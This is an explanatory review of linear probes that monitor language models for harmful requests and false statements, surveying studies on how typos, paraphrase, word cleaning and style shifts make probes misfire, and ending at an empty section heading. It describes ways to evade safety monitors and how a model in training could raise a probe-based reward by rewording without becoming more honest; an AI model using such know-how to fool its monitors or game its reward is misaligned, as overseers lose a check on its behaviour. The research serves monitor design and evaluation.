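# Inputs that mislead linear probes for harmfulness and truthfulness

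## What a probe measures and what counts as misleading it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Harmfulness probes separate requests a model should refuse from those it can safely answer, and truthfulness probes separate true statements from false ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the technique to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the inner layers of image-recognition networks in 2016. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell applied the idea to language models in 2023 to classify statements as true or false.

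A probe's score can change when the property it is meant to measure has not, or stay the same when that property has changed. Readers need to know what goes into the score to tell these errors apart and to understand why researchers disagree about their cause.

### Activations and the fitting of a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long vector of numbers for each. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step as

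h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention + MLP

where h(t, l) is the activation of token t at layer l. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term comes from a small neural network inside the layer. Because attention reaches back over the whole text, the last token's activation can carry information about all of it, and Wang and colleagues read their probes mainly from there.

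Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to find where to take the probe's input. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and reran it, each time replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the same sentence with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". If a swap pushed the model from answering FALSE towards TRUE, that activation mattered to the answer. Activations over the city's name mattered, and so did those over the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model seems to store a summary of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark took their probe's input from the full stop, at layer 15. Other designs average the score over many tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer and the best way of combining tokens both depend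 on the behaviour and the data, so a result for one truth probe may not hold for a probe that uses a different layer or combines tokens differently.

Once the place is fixed, the probe computes

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a single number. The weights determine which changes in h affect the score, and b determines where the score crosses zero. A positive score means "harmful" or "true".

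Logistic regression is the most common way to find w and b. It turns the score into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and then searches for the w and b that minimise a loss over N labelled examples, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives, for a probe of grammar, as

−(1/N) Σ [ y log σ(w·h + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·h + b)) ] + α‖w‖²

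The label y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The sum heavily penalises confident wrong answers. The last term penalises large weights. This penalty matters because, with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, many different w can fit the labels perfectly.

The difference of class means gives w without a search. It is w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. The bias b is chosen separately. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts the boundary halfway between the two projected means, so b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps w fixed and fits only b, by logistic regression.

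Difference of means and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. In a hypothetical example, an activation has two coordinates, (t + f, f), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an irrelevant feature, such as sentence length, that ranges from −3 to 3. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves the activation, but the resulting score is 2(t + f), so it also depends on sentence length. Logistic regression approaches the direction (1, −1), whose score is exactly t. It separates the data perfectly by cancelling sentence length, but this works only while sentence length affects the activation in the same way. Marks and Tegmark use a similar case to argue that the difference of means is the better guide to the truth direction, though in their tests on the larger LLaMA-2 models the two methods generalized to new datasets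 about equally well.

### Ranking against threshold

Researchers grade probes by accuracy and AUROC, and a probe can do very well on one and very badly on the other. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right at a fixed threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The invented scores below are for eight requests, with a threshold of zero throughout.

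| Request | Label | Original wording | All scores shifted | Order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 3.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| B | harmful | 2.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| C | harmful | 1.8 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| D | harmful | 0.9 | 3.9 | −1.1 |
| E | harmless | −0.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| F | harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| G | harmless | −2.2 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| H | harmless | −2.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
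| Accuracy | | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Every score in the shifted column has risen by 3. A uniform shift like this happens whenever a change of style adds the same vector d to every activation, since w·(h + d) + b is the old score plus w·d. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC stays at 1, but the probe now flags every harmless request. Lowering b by 3 restores the original scores. The scrambled column has the same accuracy, but its problem is much worse because no choice of b classifies more than five of the eight requests correctly.

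Results close to those in the shifted column occur in practice. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, fitted linear probes to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) on four chat models, and set each threshold to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts. The same thresholds flagged 12 to 20% of harmless prompts from real users. They set each threshold using only 200 prompts, but they estimate that chance alone would explain a rate of only up to about 9%. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate back to the target, but the probes then missed more jailbreaks. On Llama-2, the average share detected fell from 95% to 71%.

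*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared how well detectors' rankings and thresholds transfer across 20 subject domains. Detectors applied to a new domain had an AUROC of 0.943, against 0.952 in their original domain. With the original midpoint threshold, accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880 on average, but in the worst cases it fell to 0.556, barely above chance. How the threshold is set can also change a result. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of a well-known deception probe matched the published performance only after it copied a quirk in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens rather than whole answers.

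Resetting a threshold can take only a few labelled examples. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which studies probes on video-language models, keeps w fixed and refits only the threshold on eight labelled videos, reaching an accuracy of 0.86 on one test. This accuracy overstates how well the probe works, because only 13 to 29% of the examples in such tests were positive, and a classifier that always answered "no" would be 71 to 87% accurate. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.76. AUROC is the first measure to check when asking whether w still separates the two classes, but a monitor that has to raise alarms also needs its false-alarm rate reported.

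### The two kinds of error

A label-preserving change is an edit that leaves the property unchanged. For example, correcting a typo in a statement or translating it faithfully doesn't change whether it is true. A probe makes a sensitivity error when its score changes after such an edit, and an invariance error when its score stays the same after an edit that does change the property.

A truthfulness probe should give "The city of Paris is in France" a high score. Misspelling it as "The citty of Paris is in Frnace" doesn't change the claim, so a large drop in the score is a sensitivity error. Inserting "not" makes the statement false, so a score that stays high is an invariance error.

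For harmfulness, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a good source of pairs. It contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ from them by minimal edits, and it was built to catch chat models that refuse too much. Wang and colleagues ran harmfulness probes on the safe prompts, which include "How to kill a Python process", and got false alarms on 40 to 80% of them. A false alarm on that prompt can count as either a sensitivity error or an invariance error, depending on the sentence one compares it with. If the probe passes "How to stop a Python process", an equally harmless way to ask the same thing, the false alarm is a sensitivity error. If the comparison is "How to kill a person", which the probe rightly flags, and the score does not move when "a person" is replaced with "a Python process", it is an invariance error. An experiment therefore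 has to specify its pairs before it can claim to have found one or the other.

The terms "sensitivity error" and "invariance error" come from research on image classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both for an input x that the classifier labels correctly, where f(x) is the classifier's decision and O(x) is the label an ideal human judge would give. In a sensitivity error, the classifier's decision changes, so f(x\*) ≠ f(x), although the altered input x\* is within a small distance ε of x and supposedly keeps its label. In an invariance error, the decision stays the same, so f(x\*) = f(x), although the judge's label changes, so O(x\*) ≠ O(x).

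Applying them to probes takes two adjustments. First, text has no good counterpart to pixel distance, so the experimenter has to check the label itself. Adding one word can reverse a statement's truth, while a translation can replace nearly every word and preserve it. Second, a probe's score can change a lot without crossing the threshold, and counting only wrong decisions would miss that change.

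Tramèr and colleagues also give a reason to measure both errors together. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within a set distance could alter its decision. Then they altered images by hand, within that distance, so that human judges saw a different digit. The classifier's label matched the human label on only 12% of these images. Its designers had made it stable by making it insensitive to changes that mattered. A truth probe trained hard to ignore wording could plausibly fail in the same way and ignore "not".

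### Accidental shifts and chosen changes

Typos, paraphrases, translations and a switch to a new dataset are accidental shifts, so the natural way to measure their damage is to average over many inputs. For changes that an adversary picks for their effect on the score, the corresponding measure is robust error, which Tramèr and colleagues define as the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong answer. A probe can do well on average and badly in the worst case, because an adversary looks for the rare edit that breaks it, and that edit hardly affects the average. Researchers studying adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a classifier) have traced many such edits to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse.

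Reinforcement learning counts as adversarial under this distinction, even though no person selects the wording, because it searches for outputs that raise the score. It tries many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Fixed and refitted probes

There are two ways to study a probe's failure on changed text. Testing the old w and b on the new inputs shows whether this probe still works, which is what the operator of a monitor needs to know. Fitting a new probe on activations from the changed text shows whether a linear classifier can still find the property there at all. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) both fit and test their probes on the altered statements, because they argue that testing a trained probe elsewhere "tells us nothing about how generally the LLM can deploy its knowledge".

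The two tests can give very different results. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a deception probe on a dataset of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and got an AUROC of 0.606, while a probe fitted on that dataset reached 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original probe's w was the wrong direction for reading it.

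The same comparison works when the model changes instead of the text. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The model may have lost the remaining information, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

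A refitted probe is trained on labels from the changed data, so even when it succeeds, it may be relying on some new regularity that happens to match them. Good performance shows that the labels can be read from the activations, but not that the model represents truth or harm as such.

### The probe as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each answer. A program can check arithmetic or code, but nothing comparable exists for honesty in open-ended writing, and human graders are slow. A linear probe takes little more computation than multiplying two vectors, and it may detect information that is missing from the text. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites several experiments in which a model's activations revealed the truth while its output was wrong. *Features as Rewards* (2026) builds a training signal from probes that detect made-up entities and grade the model's corrections,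 though these probes are more complex than linear ones. If the probe has a sensitivity error, the policy (the model in training) can raise its reward by rewording an answer without making it more honest. An invariance error lets the answer get worse without lowering the reward. A bad threshold may matter less here than in a monitor, since methods such as GRPO compare several answers to the same prompt and any offset shared by their scores cancels out.

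How vulnerable a probe-based reward would be depends on why probes err, for which there are three main explanations. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to surface patterns, with the probe learning trigger words and typical phrasings instead of harm. Haller and colleagues attribute them to brittle representations, meaning that the model's encoding of truth breaks down when the wording is unfamiliar. Marks and Tegmark point to ambiguous fitting data. If all the true statements in a dataset pair things that belong together, such as "Beijing" and "China", then "true" and "closely associated" fit the labels equally well, and the probe may learn either. A probe refitted on the changed text should also fail if the representations are brittle, but it could succeed under the other two explanations.

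## The view that harmfulness probes read surface patterns

Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell sharply on new data. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes were reading surface patterns. Later experiments support part of their argument, but also suggest that much of the drop came from the prompts used to train the probes and from how their thresholds were set.

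### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar requests

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each. Each probe was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and its input was the last token's activation at the last layer. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every pair of datasets and every model.

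In a harder test, the probes were fitted with Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as the harmless set and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set. They were then run on three datasets not used for fitting. Two of these, HarmBench and AdvBench, contain only harmful requests. Probes fitted on BeaverTailsEval caught 10.5 to 30.5% of HarmBench and 12.1 to 43.4% of AdvBench. Probes fitted on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench, and one caught nothing in HarmBench. Using larger models didn't help. The third dataset, Dolly, is harmless, and the probes correctly classified 79 to 95% of it as harmless.

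Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all caught between 23 and 46% of AdvBench, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. Chat training made little difference, since probes on the base models, which hadn't had it, did about as well. The first-layer probes are the strongest evidence here that probes read surface patterns, because they reached 94 to 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data, at a depth where the model has barely begun to combine words into meanings.

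As a cruder comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which don't use the model's activations. These count how often each word, or each run of two or three words, occurs in harmful and harmless prompts, and combine the counts into odds that a prompt is harmful. On data like their training data, their accuracy ranged from 84 to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts in these datasets without understanding them. This doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words, because two classifiers can both score close to 100% for different reasons. To find out what the probes used, researchers have to change the prompts.

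### Removing the harm, then changing the wording

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous words with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the uncleaned versions of the same datasets classified only 8 to 37% of the cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless.

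They take these results as evidence that probes learn "instructional patterns", their term for typical ways of phrasing a harmful request. They take the false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts as evidence that probes also react to trigger words. The tests expose more than one kind of error.

| Change to the prompt | Correct response | Result | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, phrasing kept | Stop flagging | 63 to 92% still flagged | Invariance |
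| Cleaned prompt paraphrased | Same decision before and after | Share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17% | Sensitivity |
| Safe XSTest prompts, no comparison prompt | Don't flag | 40 to 80% flagged | Either, depending on the comparison |
| Harmful prompts from a new dataset | Flag | 0 to 43% flagged | Sensitivity in a loose sense, since the topics change too |

The cleaned prompts are the strongest evidence for the surface view, but they show only that the probe's decision usually stayed the same. The score may still have fallen. If replacing "bomb" lowered a prompt's score from 5 to 1, the probe would still flag the prompt, but it would clearly be responding to something about the bomb. A better measure would be how often a harmful prompt scores higher than its own cleaned version, which Wang and colleagues do not report. The cleaned prompts can also read a little strangely, because GPT-4o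 was told to substitute words that sound or look like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb". A request to make a book that is worded like a request to make a bomb may not resemble the prompts a probe would be used on in practice.

These probes tend to classify unfamiliar text as harmless, as they did with most of HarmBench and AdvBench. Paraphrasing makes text less familiar, so the high accuracy on paraphrased prompts may partly reflect that tendency. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have tested this. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, the result would have shown that their decisions depended almost entirely on phrasing.

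### What the fitting data taught the probes

A difference in phrasing between the training datasets may explain the missed requests. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe fitted on these two could separate them by learning that questions are harmful and commands are harmless. Such a probe would classify AdvBench prompts as harmless because they are commands ("Suggest methods for..."). Dolly contains many ordinary questions, and the probes flagged 5 to 21% of it. This explanation fits the pattern of errors well, but it is a conjecture because nobody has tested whether those probes respond to question marks.

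If this view is right, the probes learned a surface pattern because nothing in the fitting data counted against it. No harmful prompt looked like those in Alpaca, and no harmless prompt looked like those in ForbiddenQuestions. Marks and Tegmark describe this kind of ambiguity for truth. The resulting cue is a non-robust feature, since rewording a prompt can reverse it without changing whether the prompt is harmful. The cleaning experiment has the same design. Every AdvBench-style prompt in the probe's fitting data was harmful, so the probe could not learn that harmless prompts can also have that style.

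Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They tried logistic regression and a small neural network on one model, and both failed in much the same way on cleaned prompts, with accuracies of about 23 to 30%. But they trained both on the same kind of data as the SVM, so both could have learned the same shortcut.

The models' own answers also count against the broad conclusion. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models whether prompts were harmful, the answers were 96.5 to 100% correct on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. So these models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though their activations may not show the difference clearly until someone asks. Wang and colleagues didn't ask about the cleaned or XSTest prompts, on which the models might have done worse.

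Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most. Harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell in the same region, while prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. This shows that style strongly affects activations, but a probe can use a direction along which activations vary very little, and that direction would not be visible in the plot.

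Style strongly affects a model's activations even in larger collections of prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets containing about 105,000 ordinary prompts, harmful requests and attacks on AI systems. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with 89% accuracy.

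Deleting style information doesn't make probes more accurate on new datasets. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on datasets left out of the fitting fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The directions that carry style seem to carry some safety information too. Separately, Fomin deleted 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in performance on new datasets.

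### Prompts that defeat keyword matching

A fairer test of whether probes detect more than words is to train them on harmful and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with all 450 XSTest prompts, including the unsafe ones that Wang and colleagues left out. The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over each prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each with one or two types of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. For example, the probe tested on "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" was trained only on other kinds of contrast.

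On four base models the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone. One that used single words reached 0.679, and the best, which used runs of three to five characters, reached 0.728. The probes beat the best text classifier in every group on every model. The activations therefore contain information that helps separate killing a process from killing a person and that word counts don't capture. However, the baseline is weak, because it was trained on only a few hundred prompts and every test contained new vocabulary. A stronger text classifier would probably narrow the gap.

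The probes' advantage over the text classifier also shrank on a second set of prompts. This set contained 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, with labels from the benchmark's own moderation process. The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

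At their default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and 0 to 3% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. This is a milder version of the finding by Wang and colleagues, because the probes do detect more than keywords.

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after a developer replaces the model, and it did for the models in the study. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe unchanged to two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. A probe's score depends only on movement along w, so much of the rotation may not have affected it. The probes'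 performance fell far more when the prompts came from a different benchmark than when the model changed. The effect of reinforcement learning remains unclear, because the models trained that way in a preliminary run had activations almost identical to those of their base models.

### How much of the collapse is a threshold effect

Wang and colleagues report each probe's accuracy at one fixed threshold. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so an accuracy of 0% means that the probe flagged none of them. A uniform shift in the scores could produce that result even if the probe still scored every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

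Tsatsos gives an example that comes close. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. But the same probes ranked the toxic prompts above Alpaca's everyday instructions with AUROCs of 0.944 to 0.998, so a lower threshold would have caught most of them with few false alarms on everyday requests. Some of the drop may come from overfitting, because the threshold appears to have been set on the same 450 prompts used to train the probes, and probes usually give more extreme scores to their training examples.

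Part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found must have another cause. They don't report AUROCs for the new datasets, but the false alarms on Dolly limit how high those scores could be. The table gives the shares that four of their 14 probes flagged.

| Model | Harmful data used in fitting | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
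| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |

Every Dolly prompt that a probe flagged must have scored higher than every HarmBench prompt it missed. If f is the share of Dolly flagged and t the share of HarmBench flagged, then at least f(1 − t) of all the harmless–harmful pairs are in the wrong order, and

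AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For the first probe in the table, f is 0.102 and t is 0, so its AUROC can't be above 0.90. For all 14 probes, this ceiling lies between 0.83 and 0.95. No new threshold could have restored the accuracy the probes had on familiar data. Nine of them flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. The published figures are consistent with almost any AUROC below the ceiling, from a fairly good ranking to one worse than guessing.

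Results from better-trained probes give a rough idea of how much of the drop in detection comes from the threshold and how much from worse ranking. Fomin fitted a probe on every dataset except HarmBench, using the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and it caught 42.8% of HarmBench at the standard threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) measured ranking at the same layer of the same model, with a somewhat different mix of datasets, and reported an AUROC of 0.81 for HarmBench against a shared pool of benign prompts. That is much better than one would expect from a detection rate of 43%, but it still means that about one in five pairs of harmful and benign prompts is ranked in the wrong order, whereas probes tested on familiar data rank almost every pair correctly. The threshold probably accounts for much of the fall to single-digit detection rates, and the rest is a real loss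 of ranking. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could compute the missing AUROCs and measure the split directly.

### What varied data and other designs add

Varied fitting data makes the largest difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' best probe caught 41.7% of AdvBench, while the probe Fomin fitted on all the other datasets caught 90.8%. The comparison is loose, because Fomin used about a hundred times as many prompts, from many more sources. The rate on HarmBench rose much less, from 29.0% to 42.8%, and reading the activation at a later token raised it to 65%.

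Varied training data didn't remove the gap between familiar and new data either. Fomin's classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 on prompts from the datasets used to fit it, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of the fitting. Three other models lost between 8 and 16.5 points. Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a prompt came from, and the best of them raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* similarly reports that new probe designs handled the shift from short to long inputs, but that broad generalisation also required diverse training data.

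David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B this raised the HarmBench AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91. The average gain over nine datasets was smaller, at just under 4 points, and a third model, from the Qwen family, gained very little. This fits with the earlier finding that chat models judge harm well when asked to. Oddly, asking the model to label messages "A" or "B", with no mention of malice, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". David and Fomin accept that their added instruction is the kind of phrasing pattern Wang and colleagues warn about, and they don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness.

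Probes that read a single token are also sensitive to typos, a weakness unrelated to the choice of datasets. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typos to prompts without changing what the user was asking for, so any resulting change in score was a sensitivity error. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A typo greatly changes the activation at its own token but affects later tokens much less. A probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost less than one point on the same test, though averaging helped less with some other patterns of typos.

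Anthropic's production probes use a similar kind of smoothing during training. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe linear probes that monitor a conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model is writing its answer. In place of the score at a single token t, they use the average over the last M tokens:

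z̄(t) = (1/M) Σ [w·h(t−k) + b], for k = 0 to M−1

With M set to 16, one alarming word can't trigger a flag by itself. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the loss. Each training label covers a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation often opens with a passage that could also begin a harmless one, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. They instead weighted each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄(t)/τ), where the constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A low score early in a harmful conversation then adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless one adds a lot. Smoothing and weighting each improved detection, and the best results came from combining both with activations from every layer.

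To test whether one direction is enough for a concept as broad as harm, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, fitted 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each category of harm, such as weapons or employment scams. The 55 directions were nearly the same. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. Each probe compared harmful questions from one benchmark with harmless prompts from Alpaca, so the shared direction could equally be a general direction for harm or the difference in style between the two sources.

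Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and fitted new probes, which were still highly accurate, so more than one direction contained information that separated the two sets. Combining all 55 probes did not make them reliable on new data. A classifier that flagged a prompt if any of the 55 probes did averaged 60 to 65% accuracy across layers on HarmBench and a set of school maths problems, depending on which part of the model supplied the activations. Some of the words that triggered the probes most strongly, including "say", "top" and "stopped", had nothing to do with harm.

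Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, let several directions interact. They start with an ordinary linear probe and add squared and higher terms:

score = b + w·h + Σ λ_r (u_r·h)² + …

Each u_r is an additional direction, and λ_r is its weight. On some models, adding these terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt. The training and test prompts came from the same large, varied collection, so the gain shows that a linear probe misses usable information. It doesn't show whether the extra terms would improve accuracy on a different dataset, and they could just as easily fit the prompts' style more closely.

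None of these designs has stopped probes from confusing a request's subject with its purpose. The Anthropic probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from a small language model, with a tiny fraction of the compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues address this by limiting the probe's role. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier, and the system then based its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. It would have refused only 0.05% of requests. If the probe's score alone served as a training reward, no second classifier would correct it.

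## The view that the model's own representation of truth depends on familiar wording

Haller and colleagues attribute these errors to the language model rather than the probe. If they are right that the model's activations stop separating true from false statements when the wording is unfamiliar, fitting a truth probe on better data won't fix the errors, because the activations would contain little information about truth. Experiments from 2026 confirm that unusual wording weakens this separation, but mostly by a moderate amount.

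### The experiment

Haller and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, on four datasets. True-False contains short statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three datasets are multiple-choice. MMLU has exam questions, OpenBookQA has questions that need some reasoning as well as recall, and TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions. The researchers paired each multiple-choice question with one of its candidate answers and counted the pair as true if the answer was right.

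They then altered the text in five ways:

- typos, with one to five random character edits per statement
- punctuation noise, with a stray mark every 25 characters at the mildest level and every 5 at the harshest
- "Yoda speak", which moves clauses into an order like "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, which reverses each statement's truth, so its label flips too

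Three methods measured how well true and false statements could still be told apart. Two of them, a linear probe and a small neural network, read the activation of the statement's last token. The third, P(True), uses no trained classifier. It prompts the model with six worked examples and a question about whether the new statement is correct, then compares the probabilities of the two possible answers.

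Haller and colleagues refitted the two probes on each altered version of a dataset. They split the altered statements into six parts, fitted the probes on five and tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until every part had been tested. A low score therefore can't be explained by a direction that works only on unaltered text.

### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

The training data of most models is secret, so nobody can look up how familiar a sentence is to them. Haller and colleagues used perplexity instead, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N it is

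PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(u_i | earlier tokens) )

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16. In a text of 30 tokens, the same typo would raise it by only about 15%, so perplexity depends on a text's length as well as on how unusual its words are.

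Because the OLMo models' training data is public, Haller and colleagues could count how often the six-token sequences in each version of True-False appeared in it. Versions with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and the logarithm of the average count. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable but loose proxy for unfamiliarity.

### What happened to the scores

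On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC fell for all three as typos, punctuation marks and Yoda-style word order raised the statements' perplexity. It also fell on the other three datasets, where the neural-network probe's AUROC had started between 0.75 and 0.98.

Haller and colleagues tested whether the AUROC fell because the model had never known some of the answers, with those weaker cases failing first. They kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark run. The AUROC was higher on these questions but fell about as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 for the neural-network probe against −0.53 on the full set. Ignorance of the original facts therefore doesn't explain the fall. However, the model had answered those questions in their original wording, and might have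 got many of them wrong once the text was full of noise.

To compare models and datasets, Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUROC against perplexity and reported its slope. They interpret a steeper negative slope as a sign of a more brittle representation.

| Model | Neural-network probe, True-False | Linear probe, True-False | P(True), True-False | Neural-network probe, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
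| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B base | −1.45 | −0.79 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B chat | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.66 |
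| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.20 |

The other two datasets fall in between for Llama 3.1 8B, with slopes for the neural-network probe of −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −0.46 on TruthfulQA.

### Why the slopes are hard to interpret

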